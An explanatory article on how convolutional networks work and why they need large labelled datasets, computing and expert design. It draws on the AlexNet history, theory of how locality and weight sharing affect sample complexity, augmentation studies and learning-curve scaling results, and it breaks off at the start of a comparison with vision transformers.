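# Why convolutional networks need large labelled datasets, costly computing and expert design, and whom the cost keeps out

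## What is a convolutional network and what goes into building one?

A convolutional neural network, or convolutional network, is a computer program that recognises patterns in data laid out on a grid, most often photographs. It scores a picture against each category on a fixed list, such as a thousand everyday objects or only "benign" and "malignant". A training procedure sets the program's many adjustable values, called weights or parameters, using example pictures already labelled with the right answer, so programmers don't write the rules that lead from pixels to categories. Yann LeCun and colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs trained early convolutional networks on handwritten digits. By 1998 their LeNet-5 had an error rate below 1%, and variants of it went into commercial use reading the amounts on bank cheques, according to *LeNet*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

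Photographs of ordinary things proved much harder, and convolutional networks became the standard tool for them only after 2012. Since then, the usual view has been that a good network requires large numbers of labelled images, expensive computing and a specialist to design it, which prevents most people from building one. How true this is depends on how the networks work and what the builder wants from them.

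### From pixels to scores

A digital image is an array of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels high and 224 wide consists of three grids of that size, one each for red, green and blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and another adjustable number called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer could. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero.

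In a fully connected layer, the simplest kind, each unit takes in every number from the previous layer and multiplies each by a separate weight. Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* gives the example of a one-megapixel grey photograph feeding a layer of only 1,000 units, which requires a billion weights. The layer also applies different weights to a cat's pixels when the cat is on the left of a photograph than when it is on the right, so the network has to learn that both are cats. According to lecture notes from Princeton University, it can learn this only from vast amounts of data.

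A convolutional layer replaces all those separate weights with a few small filters. A filter (also called a kernel) is a little grid of weights, say 3 × 3, repeated for each of the three colours, so 27 weights in all. Lay it over one corner of the image, multiply each weight by the pixel value beneath it, add the products and the bias, and the result is one number. Then slide the filter along by one pixel and do the same again, until it has covered the whole picture. In symbols, the output at row i and column j is

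y(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v, c) · x(i + u, j + v, c)

where x is the image, w the filter, b the bias, and the sum runs over the filter's rows u, its columns v and the colours c. The outputs form a new grid, the feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. Take a grey image and a filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. On an evenly lit patch it gives 0. On a patch whose columns have brightness 10, 10 and 200 it gives 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. It is a detector for vertical edges, and because the weights stay the same at every position, it detects them anywhere in the frame.

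This arrangement assumes that nearby pixels in an image are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. Because of the second assumption, the network uses the same weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton called both assumptions "strong and mostly correct" in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012).

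Many networks place pooling layers between convolutional layers to shrink the feature maps. The usual method, max-pooling, divides a map into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. That leaves a quarter of the numbers, and a small shift of the object often leaves the result unchanged. Units in deeper layers also draw on larger patches of the image. O'Shea and Nash (2015) show in *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* that, in a stack of 3 × 3 layers, a unit in the first layer draws on a 3 × 3 patch, one in the second on 5 × 5, and one in the third on 7 × 7. Early filters in a trained network tend to respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later layers combine these into textures and then parts of objects.

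At the end, one or more fully connected layers turn the last feature maps into one score per category. The softmax function then converts the scores to probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one.

### How much the sharing saves

Suppose the first layer applies 64 filters of size 3 × 3 to a 224 × 224 colour image, padded with zeros so that each feature map is also 224 × 224. Each filter has 27 weights (3 × 3 for each of the three colour channels) and a bias, so the layer has 64 × 28 = 1,792 parameters. Its output has 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 numbers. A fully connected layer with the same input and output would need a weight for every input-output pair, or 150,528 × 3,211,264, about 4.8 × 10¹¹. At four bytes each, they would take up nearly two terabytes.

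An intermediate design separates the two assumptions by making each output depend only on its own 3 × 3 patch while giving every position its own weights.

| Layer | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | about 4.8 × 10¹¹ | about 4.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Local patches, separate weights | about 90 million | about 87 million |
| Convolutional (local patches, shared weights) | 1,792 | about 87 million |

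Looking only at local patches reduces both columns by a factor of more than 5,000. Sharing then cuts the parameters by a further factor of about 50,000, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic, since the filter still has to visit every position. A convolutional layer therefore has very few parameters to learn but still needs a fairly large amount of computation. Whole networks show the same imbalance. In a ten-category version of the 2012 network built for Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, the convolutional layers hold 8% of the parameters and do 95% of the multiplications.

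### Training on labelled images

Training from scratch starts with random weights, so the network can only guess at first. The training procedure runs a small batch of images through the network and compares the output with the labels, which are the correct categories for those images. This comparison produces a number called the loss. For classification, the loss on one image is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. The loss is zero if that probability is one, and about 6.9 if the network gives equal probability to each of 1,000 categories.

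An algorithm called backpropagation then works from the output layer back to the input and calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This collection of slopes is the gradient. Each weight now takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss averaged over the batch, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The update is then repeated with the next batch. This method is gradient descent, called stochastic gradient descent when each step uses only a sample of the images, as it does here. Krizhevsky and colleagues used batches of 128 and went through 1.2 million images roughly 90 times, for a total of more than 800,000 steps.

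Training uses the label only to compute the loss, but without it gradient descent has no slope to follow. The computing goes into repeating the training steps. Gradient descent adjusts only the weights, so someone has to design the architecture beforehand, choosing the number of layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. Someone also has to choose the training recipe, which consists of the learning rate, the schedule for lowering it and the other training settings.

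A network with enough weights can reach a very low loss by learning coincidences in its training images, such as a background that happens to appear behind most of the lorries. It then does well on those images but badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting that can't be detected from the error on the training images. Builders therefore divide their labelled images into a training set for the gradient steps, a validation set for choosing between designs and settings, and a test set that they leave unused until the end. A builder who repeatedly picks the design that scores best on the test set will soon have a score that overstates how well the network handles new images. In the contest that made convolutional networks famous, the training, validation and test sets held about 1.2 million, 50,000 and 150,000 images, so validation and testing alone required about 200,000 labelled images.

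### AlexNet, 2012

For about two decades after LeCun's first results, most computer vision systems used learning only to sort images into categories, based on measurements that researchers had designed by hand. Datasets were also small, typically tens of thousands of labelled images.

ImageNet made labelled image datasets much larger. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, led the project, which gathered pictures from the web and paid crowd workers to label them. By the early 2010s it had over 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 an annual contest used a subset with 1,000 categories. The 2012 edition of that subset, with about 1.28 million training images, is now known as the ImageNet-1k benchmark. Contestants reported two error rates. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's first guess is wrong, or 100% minus top-1 accuracy. Top-5 error is the share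 for which the right category is not among the model's five most probable guesses.

The network that won in 2012, later named AlexNet, came from Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton. It had 60 million parameters in eight layers, five convolutional and three fully connected. One training run took between five and six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Graphics processors (GPUs) are designed to do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once, which is what convolution requires. Dive into Deep Learning estimates that the run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations on real numbers (FLOP) and that an ordinary processor of the time would have needed well over a month.

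The winning entry had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used hand-designed measurements. The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. One network alone reached 18.2%, still 8 points better than the runner-up, and five similar ones averaged together reached 16.4%. The other two had first trained on all 15 million images in ImageNet. At five to six days each, training the five plain networks would have occupied the two-card machine for about four weeks. The winning result therefore took several times as much computing as the usual description of AlexNet, as one network trained for six days, suggests.

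The network's designers chose every part of its structure by hand. The first layer had 96 filters of size 11 × 11, moving four pixels at a time; the second had 256 filters of size 5 × 5; the remaining three used 3 × 3. The network was too big for one graphics card, so the designers put half the filters on each of two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. Other choices made up for a shortage of labels. A label picking one category out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, or some 12 million bits over the training set, and the designers found this too little to set 60 million parameters without considerable overfitting. They enlarged the set with random crops and mirror images, and added dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, so making up for the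 shortage of labels took more computing.

The settings also took time to get right. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a history for the Computer History Museum, Hsu (2025) describes how Krizhevsky kept adjusting and retraining the network for about a year on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. During a run, he lowered the learning rate by hand, dividing it by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving.

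Explanations of the win agree that data and computing mattered but differ about what else did. The 2017 republication of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* states in its prologue that for deep networks to succeed "they needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation", and its epilogue calls Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient. Dive into Deep Learning adds modelling practices, including ReLU, dropout and artificially enlarging the dataset. DanNet, a convolutional network that a Swiss laboratory had trained on GPUs, won four image recognition contests in 2011, but by Hsu's account the field took little notice because the datasets were small. This supports the emphasis on data, though it is evidence about what persuaded people as much as about what made the networks work.

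The 2012 measurements show that design contributed to AlexNet's accuracy. Removing any one of the middle convolutional layers lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 points, although each held no more than 1% of the parameters. A smaller test network reached a given training error six times faster with ReLU than with the older function it replaced, and AlexNet's designers thought they could not have experimented with networks this large without it. They ran no matching test with fewer labelled images, so their paper can't show whether data, computing or design mattered most. Experts were still needed, but they now designed the network that learns the filters instead of the filters themselves. Designers have since revised most of AlexNet's particular choices, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Modern Convolutional Neural Networks* traces the decade of new architectures in which they did so.

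### Three requirements and three jobs

Building a convolutional network requires labelled data, computing and design skill. How much of each a builder needs depends heavily on the job, and AlexNet's history includes all three jobs that people tend to treat as one.

Frontier researchers try to reach a lower error than anyone has before or to design a new architecture. Their work includes every abandoned attempt, which for AlexNet meant a year of adjusting and retraining. Training from scratch is narrower work, in which the builder takes a known architecture, starts from random weights and uses only the labelled images for the task. Anyone who repeated AlexNet's published settings in 2013 needed the 1.2 million labelled images and five or six days of training on similar graphics cards, but could skip the year of adjusting.

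Adapting a trained model starts with weights that earlier training has already made useful. The Toronto group built two of the seven networks in its winning entry this way. It pretrained them on ImageNet's 15 million images and then fine-tuned them, which means it continued the training on images from the task at hand. One of these networks, used alone, had a top-5 error of 16.6%, against 18.2% for the network trained from scratch, but it also had an extra layer, so the gain is not purely due to pretraining. A builder who can download someone else's pretrained weights has to pay only for the fine-tuning.

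## Why does training need so many labelled examples?

A network trained from scratch must learn everything about its categories from labelled images. Convolution should reduce the number of images needed, because shared filters leave far fewer parameters to set, and fewer parameters usually take fewer examples to fit. But even with 1.2 million labelled photographs, AlexNet's designers had to work hard to limit overfitting.

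Convolutional networks need many labelled examples because convolution builds in only some of the assumptions needed to classify images, and the network must learn the rest from data. Every learning method needs some inductive bias, meaning assumptions about the solution made before it sees any data. A method that assumed only that similar images tend to share a label would need a training image close to every picture it might meet. Its sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error, would grow exponentially with the number of independent ways in which pictures vary. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about 50 such dimensions for ImageNet. Covering them would take on the order of e⁵⁰ images, which is more than 10²⁰, whereas ImageNet has about 10⁷. Convolution supplies part of the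 missing bias, and theorists have worked out how far it reduces sample complexity in a series of simplified settings.

### How much data convolution saves

One of the simplest convolutional networks slides a single filter of m weights along an input of d numbers and adds up the results, with no nonlinear function. The fully connected version is ordinary linear regression with d weights. Du, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional Neural Network?* that reducing the typical prediction error to ε takes about m/ε² examples with the filter and at least about d/ε² with the regression, leaving aside constants and logarithms. For a filter of 27 weights on a colour image of 150,528 numbers, the second figure is roughly 5,600 times the first. The filter reduces the number of examples needed, but halving the error still takes four times as many with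 either model.

The proof assumes that a network of exactly this form, plus random noise, produced the labels. It also assumes that the inputs vary in every direction and contain few extreme values. No single linear filter can tell cats from dogs, so the factor of 5,600 doesn't apply to photographs.

The comparison itself also has a gap, as *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) points out. The d/ε² figure applies to learning any linear function, while m/ε² applies only to learning a convolutional one. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional network, with the unneeded weights set to zero and the others made equal, so it might also learn the convolutional task from few examples. Since both networks can represent the answer, ruling this out requires looking at what training does.

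Li and colleagues found a task on which training does make the difference. The input is a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the label records whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A convolutional network can learn this from a fixed number of examples, however large d is. A fully connected network trained by ordinary gradient descent needs a number that grows in proportion to d². For a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, d is 3,072 and d² is about 9.4 million, although the theorem gives only the rate of growth, not the actual count.

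The reason is a symmetry in the training. Random starting weights drawn from a bell curve favour no direction in the space of possible images. If the same rotation of that space scrambles every training and test image, each new "pixel" is a mixture of all the old ones. The pictures look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network ends up making the same predictions as it would with the original images. For this network, the real pixel grid is one of infinitely many coordinate systems, and it needs examples to learn which one matters.

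A smaller example from the same paper shows why a learner with the rotation symmetry needs so many examples. Each input has a single nonzero entry, +1 or −1, at one of d positions, and the label is the sign of that entry. The learner can predict only from how much a new input overlaps with the training inputs. If the nonzero entry is at a position not seen in training, every overlap is zero and the learner has to guess. After d/2 examples, at least half the positions are still new, so it gets at least a quarter of all cases wrong on average. A convolutional network avoids this because its filters depend on how the pixels are arranged. Some popular training methods, such as Adam, lack the full rotation symmetry but still treat the pixels as interchangeable. For those, Li and colleagues proved a smaller gap, of order d examples against a constant number.

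Theorists have disagreed about whether convolutional networks owe their advantage more to locality (processing only small patches) or to weight sharing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) argue for locality in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*. In their task, the input is a string of n bits and the label depends on k neighbouring bits at one fixed place. Gradient descent trains a convolutional network on this efficiently as long as k is no larger than about log n. A fully connected network of reasonable size fails to start learning, because its random initial weights don't favour any set of k bits over the others. With 1,000 bits and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ such sets, and the gradient towards the right one is vanishingly small. A locally connected network, which processes small patches but has separate weights for each position, does just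 as well as the convolutional one. Weight sharing could not have helped in this task, because the pattern never moves. The result is also more about computing and network size than the number of examples.

An object can appear in different parts of a photograph. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) model this in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*. They divide the input into k patches of p numbers each, put a fixed pattern or its negative in one randomly chosen patch, and fill the rest with noise. The label shows which of the two they used. The table gives the order of growth they proved for the number of labelled examples each type of network needs, with an example that leaves out constants and the effect of the noise level.

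| Network | Examples needed | With k = 100 and p = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²p | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | between kp and k(k + p) | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | at most k + p | 200 |

A fully connected network's need for labelled examples grows by a factor of k because it must find out where the patches are, and by another factor of k because it must learn the pattern separately in each patch. Locality removes the first factor and weight sharing removes the second. Both assumptions therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed when the pattern moves, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's argument for locality alone holds only when the pattern stays in one place.

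Recent work suggests that weight sharing reduces the number of training examples needed by less on photographs than it would if the parts of an image were unrelated. In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, Mori and Weber (2026) worked out exactly how convolutional and locally connected networks learn in a model with P positions. If the contents of the positions are unrelated, both networks follow the same learning path, but the convolutional one moves exactly P times faster because each example corrects its shared filter from all P positions at once. If the positions resemble each other, as neighbouring parts of a photograph do, a flaw in the shared filter produces similar errors everywhere, which add up, while the locally connected network's separate filters make different errors that partly cancel. In that case, with the learning rate tuned for each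 network, the locally connected one performs better in short training runs and the convolutional one in long runs. The model has only two layers, uses random numbers for images and gives every pair of positions the same correlation, so the result doesn't establish the size of the reduction on real pictures, but it is a reason to expect less than a factor of P.

### What convolution leaves to the data

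In all of these results, convolution helps by handling changes in a pattern's position, but photographs of the same thing differ in many other ways. The vertical-edge filter from the earlier example gives 570 on an upright edge, 0 on the same edge turned on its side, and 285 when the light halves. A network can learn other filters for other orientations, and later layers can learn to treat a dim edge like a bright one, but convolution itself doesn't make them do so. It also doesn't relate the front of a car to its back, or a dog that fills the frame to one in the distance.

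Backgrounds also add to the number of examples needed, because a label names the category without marking which pixels belong to it. Convolution processes a lorry and the motorway behind it in the same way. The network can learn to tell them apart only from pictures of lorries in other places, or of motorways without lorries.

Convolutional networks tolerate shifts in position less well than the theory suggests. Many convolutional and pooling layers move by several pixels at a time to save computing, so a small shift of the picture can change which details they detect. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) calculated that one well-known network, InceptionResNetV2, is guaranteed to give the same answer for only about one in 3,600 possible shifts. They also tested three other standard networks by moving pictures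 a single pixel, a change no person would notice. This changed the top answer for 5% to 14% of ordinary crops, and for 11% to 29% of shrunken pictures placed on a black background. The higher figures come from pictures unlike those in training, which suggests that the networks had learned much of their tolerance to shifts from examples.

In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) measured how much a network's internal description of an ImageNet picture changes when someone shifts, enlarges, rotates or recolours the picture, both before and after training. An untrained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, was not particularly tolerant of shifts. Training made it so, and also made it more tolerant of changes in colour and brightness. After training, a vision transformer, a newer design with far less built-in knowledge of images, was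 slightly more tolerant of shifts than the convolutional network. Training also made the networks less tolerant of rotation, so they had adapted to the kinds of variation in ImageNet rather than becoming steadier in general. That variation was mostly in appearance and differed between categories, so examples of how sofas vary may do little to help a network learn how birds vary.

### The rules by which parts form objects

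A network has to learn from labelled images how pose and light vary, and also how parts combine into objects. Edges make up an eye, eyes and a muzzle make up a face, and a face on a certain kind of body makes a dog, with many acceptable versions at each stage. To find out how many examples it takes to learn this composition, Cagnetta and colleagues invented the random hierarchy model, an artificial task in which they could set the amount of structure exactly.

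The model generates each example from the label downwards. Each label can produce any of m groups of s high-level features, each of those features can produce any of m groups of s smaller features, and so on through L levels. The m alternatives for one feature are synonyms, since swapping one for another never changes the label. Here m is the number of synonyms, not the filter size. The researchers choose the rules at random once, then keep them fixed, and no two labels or features can produce the same group. The network receives only the bottom row of sᴸ symbols and the label, not the rules or the levels in between.

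They trained networks on ever larger sets and noted the size, P*, at which the test error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. For deep networks with n_c categories it followed the formula

P* ≈ n_c · mᴸ

The number of different inputs that the rules can produce grows very quickly with depth. With ten categories, ten synonyms and two parts per feature, a three-level example involves seven choices, which gives 10⁷ possible inputs per category. A network with a single hidden layer learned the task only after training on a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs.

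| Levels (L) | Symbols per input | Examples for a deep network | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 16 | 100,000 | 10¹⁶ |

Depth therefore makes the number of labelled examples the network needs achievable, but still large. Each extra level of composition multiplies that number by m, which is ten here.

The formula comes from comparing real differences between categories with differences due to chance. Training can get started only if some small group of symbols appears more often in one category than in another. Random rules create such differences, but each level weakens them. If v is the number of different symbols at each level, there are mv possible groups at the bottom, and the mᴸ chains of choices leading down from a category are spread over them. A group's frequency therefore differs between categories by a relative amount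 of about 1/√(mᴸ/mv). In a training set of P examples, a given group appears at a given place in a given category about P/(n_c·mv) times, so chance alone shifts its frequency by a relative amount of about 1/√(P/(n_c·mv)). The two amounts are equal at P = n_c·mᴸ, and with more examples the real differences exceed those due to chance. As a check, Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the task without the real differences. Deep convolutional networks did little better than guessing in most cases, even after training on over 90% of all possible inputs.

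This largely resolves the paradox. On the random hierarchy model, deep fully connected networks needed about as many examples as convolutional ones. In a simplified version of the argument, sharing weights across positions weakens the signal and the noise by the same factor, so the number of examples needed doesn't change. With convolution, a network no longer needs extra examples to learn where things are, but it still needs examples to learn which things can stand in for one another.

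A later variant shows both data requirements together. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) let each part sit anywhere in a small slot with s₀ blank spaces, so the parts of an object can shift slightly against each other. Convolutional networks then needed about (s₀ + 1)²·n_c·mᴸ examples. The requirement for locally connected networks, which don't share weights, had the same n_c·mᴸ term, but its first factor was (s₀ + 1)ᴸ and another factor also grew with depth. With two blanks and four levels, this freedom of position multiplies the number of examples needed by 9 with weight sharing and by at least 81 without it.

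Until recently the formula rested on experiments and the informal signal-and-noise argument. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved that a deep convolutional network can learn such a task from roughly mᴸ examples if gradient descent trains it one layer at a time. Their proof needs a network whose layers match the levels of the hierarchy, so someone must know in advance how many parts each feature has. The claim that shallow networks must fail with this many examples is still a conjecture.

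It is harder to judge how much of this applies to photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues tried the formula on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten categories. Assuming three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, they estimated that training would need about 1,000 to 30,000 images, which is comparable with what modern networks need. But they chose these values because they seemed reasonable and did not measure them on the pictures. With a fourth level, the range would have been about 6,000 to 500,000, so the agreement is only weak support for the formula.

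Better evidence comes from behaviour that the model was not tuned to match. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those with lower test error also change their output less when someone slightly warps a picture, and this sensitivity falls as the training set grows. Tomasini and Wyart's variant reproduces both patterns. The thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also reports evidence that the hierarchy captures important properties of real data. Still, real photo datasets contain mislabelled examples, ambiguous parts, and features that range from very common to very rare, which the basic model leaves out. It is best used to explain why the number of examples needed climbs so fast with the complexity of the categories, and a builder can't use it to work out how many pictures of birds to collect.

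### Invariance supplied by hand

The builder of a network already knows some things that convolution leaves out, such as that a mirrored cat is still a cat. Data augmentation puts this knowledge into the training set by making altered copies of each labelled image and keeping the label. The usual alterations are random crops, mirror images, small rotations and changes of colour or contrast, and the training program normally makes a new random version each time it uses an image.

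In theory, augmentation can save about as many labelled examples as building shift symmetry into the network. Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*, studied a hidden pattern that appears in r shifted versions. A network without weight sharing needed about r times as many examples as a convolutional one. When they showed the same network every example in all r positions, the difference disappeared, apart from logarithmic factors. However, each training step needed more computing because it had to process r copies of each example.

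Bouchacourt and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on ImageNet without augmentation and reached a top-1 accuracy of 63.5%. The standard random crops, which change both the position and the size of the object, raised it to 70.1%. Random shifts, which change only the position, raised it to 69.1%. Most of the gain therefore came from training the network to handle changes in position, which its architecture was supposed to do already.

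In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without augmentation on subsets of CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10. They then worked out how many more real images the network trained without augmentation would have needed to match the augmented one. With 50,000 real images, a strong mixture of 14 kinds of alteration helped as much as adding about 100,000 more. The benefit of this mixture faded quickly as the number of real images grew, because some of its distortions produce images unlike any in the real data. Mirroring images helped less at first, but its benefit lasted longer as the dataset grew. Extrapolation suggests it would still help at 350,000 images.

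Tripling a dataset with only extra computing is worthwhile, especially for builders with few labels. But augmentation covers only the variation that someone can describe as a simple operation on pixels. Cropping or recolouring a picture can't turn the front of a car into its back, or one breed of dog into another. The builder also has to know which alterations are safe. Mirroring does no harm to a picture of a cat, for example, but it turns a "b" into a "d". What the network learns from augmentation may also not apply to very different pictures. Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained with random crops tolerated shifts mainly in pictures that resembled the training set, in which photographers had tended to put the object near the middle and at a typical size.

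### Must there be more images than parameters?

A simpler, popular explanation is that a network needs at least as many training images as it has parameters, so networks with millions of parameters need millions of images. The idea comes from solving equations, where finding ten unknowns takes ten equations, or more if the measurements are noisy. It works in some settings, such as the linear model of Du and colleagues, where the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of weights in the filter.

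A deep network with more parameters doesn't necessarily need more labelled examples. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with only one training image for every 50 parameters, and Geiping and colleagues observe that vision networks often have orders of magnitude more parameters than training images. When Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained convolutional and fully connected networks of many sizes on CIFAR-10, the convolutional ones did better at every number of parameters, and having many parameters did no harm. Cagnetta and colleagues made their networks wide enough to fit every training label and found that widening them further didn't help. Their formula for the number of examples needed includes the number of categories, synonyms and levels, but not the size of the network.

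Waber and colleagues compared the same network with and without augmentation. The number of parameters was identical, but the number of examples the network needed differed by a factor of r. This clearly shows that the number of parameters alone does not determine how many examples a network needs.

The rule fails because it treats each parameter as a separate unknown that the data must determine. When a network has far more parameters than training images, a vast number of settings fit the training labels perfectly. Gradient descent only has to reach one that also works on new images, and which one it reaches depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the training method and the augmentation. This is why the symmetry of training mattered so much in the work of Li and colleagues, whose limit holds for fully connected networks of any width or depth.

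Overfitting remains a real danger, but AlexNet's designers reduced it without removing any parameters. A smaller network also doesn't necessarily need a smaller dataset. In the random hierarchy model, the examples are needed to distinguish real regularities from chance, and that takes the same number however compact the network is. The number of examples needed depends on the pictures and the training procedure as well as the network, so a builder can't work it out from the parameter count. The practical way to find it is to train on larger and larger subsets and measure how the test error falls.

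## How much does accuracy gain from more labelled images?

A plot of test error against the number of training images is a learning curve. On many tasks it roughly follows a power law:

error ≈ a · n^(−β) + c

Here n is the number of training images, a sets the height of the curve, β sets how steeply it falls, and c is the error that remains however many images are added, such as error caused by wrong labels in the test set.

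If there is no floor (c = 0), halving the error means multiplying the number of images by 2^(1/β), which is four if β is 0.5 and about ten if β is 0.3. Going from 40% error to 10% takes two halvings, so it needs 16 times the images if β is 0.5 and about 100 times if β is 0.3. With a floor, each halving takes more images. If the floor is 5 points of a 25% error, halving the total means cutting the other 20 points to 7.5, which takes about 26 times the images at β = 0.3.

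### The curve for ImageNet

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu measured how accuracy changes with the number of labelled images. They trained ResNets on subsets of ImageNet-1k with 1 to 800 images per category. For each subset, they tried networks with 89,000 to 121 million parameters to find the size that gave the lowest error.

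With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Beyond that, error fell as a power law in the number of images, with an exponent β of 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5 error. Each doubling of the dataset cut top-1 error by about a fifth. Halving top-1 error took 9.4 times as many images, while halving top-5 error took only 4.1 times as many, so the benefit of extra images depends on which mistakes are counted.

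Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. The linear model of Du and colleagues, for instance, has β = 0.5. Nobody had explained why top-1 error fell more slowly, or why the exponents that Hestness and colleagues found in translation and language modelling were smaller still.

They also found that a better design moved the whole curve down without making it steeper. If that is right, improving the design has the same effect as multiplying the size of the dataset by a fixed factor. An architecture that cuts top-1 error by a tenth at every dataset size would help as much as collecting 40% more images. But the image experiments covered only ResNets, so the evidence that different architectures share a slope comes mainly from language and speech. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, also mentions fits with exponents of 0.3 and 0.7. It calls the power law only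 a good candidate, because few studies had tested it statistically against other formulas.

### Three hundred million images

Between 2012 and 2017 networks and processors grew quickly, but most researchers kept training on the same million or so ImageNet pictures. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of more data in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, using JFT-300M, a far larger private collection held by Google.

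JFT-300M held 300 million images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels using signals from web pages and users, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, the algorithm sometimes confused tortoises with tortoiseshell glasses. The categories also varied widely in size. Flowers had more than two million images, while over 3,000 categories had fewer than 100 each.

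Sun and colleagues pretrained ResNet-101 on JFT-300M. Four passes through the images took 50 graphics processors about two months. They then fine-tuned the network on ImageNet-1k, where it reached a top-1 accuracy of 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained from scratch. Using some 250 times as many images had cut the error rate by less than a tenth. The gain remained when the researchers removed test pictures that had near-copies in JFT-300M, so this overlap doesn't explain it.

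If the JFT images had helped as much as extra ImageNet images, the error would have been near 4%, according to Baidu's curve. They helped much less, partly because of the wrong labels and partly because most of them showed things outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Builders therefore can't use a learning curve for a task's own images to predict how much the same number of loosely related images would improve accuracy.

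The benefit was clearer in object detection, where a network must also locate each object in the picture. On the COCO benchmark, pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised the average precision score from 34.3 to 36.7. Sun and colleagues also pretrained on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling added a similar number of points. A power law with a small β would look much the same over a limited range, because n^(−β) is then close to 1 − β·ln n. Only the power law can continue indefinitely, since a logarithmic rise would eventually take the score past 100.

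The researchers thought their results understated the benefit of more data, because they had used training settings developed for about a million images. The detection score was also still rising when they stopped training. It was 35.0 after 1.3 passes through the images and 36.8 after four.

### Why larger networks gained more

In the same detection tests, ResNet-50 gained 1.87 points from the larger dataset and ResNet-152 gained 3. An earlier study had found no further improvement at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues suspected this was partly because it used older, less capable networks.

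A network of fixed size can represent only a limited number of distinctions. Once it has learned the ones that reduce the loss most, it has no capacity left for the finer differences that further images contain, and its curve levels off. The floor c therefore depends on the network as well as on the labels, and is lower for a larger network.

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) showed this over a much wider range in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. They trained vision transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. One of the smallest networks reached the same accuracy regardless of dataset size, while the largest still improved when the dataset grew from 1 billion to 3 billion images.

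A larger network can reach a given accuracy after processing fewer images. In one ImageNet test, a small network had to process nearly 100 times as many images during pretraining, counting repeats, to match a much larger one. Larger networks learned more from each image and kept improving for longer, but they need more computing per image.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and lets every patch use information from every other patch in each layer. It has to learn from data which patches belong together, so a convolutional network should do better with few images and lose its advantage as the dataset grows.

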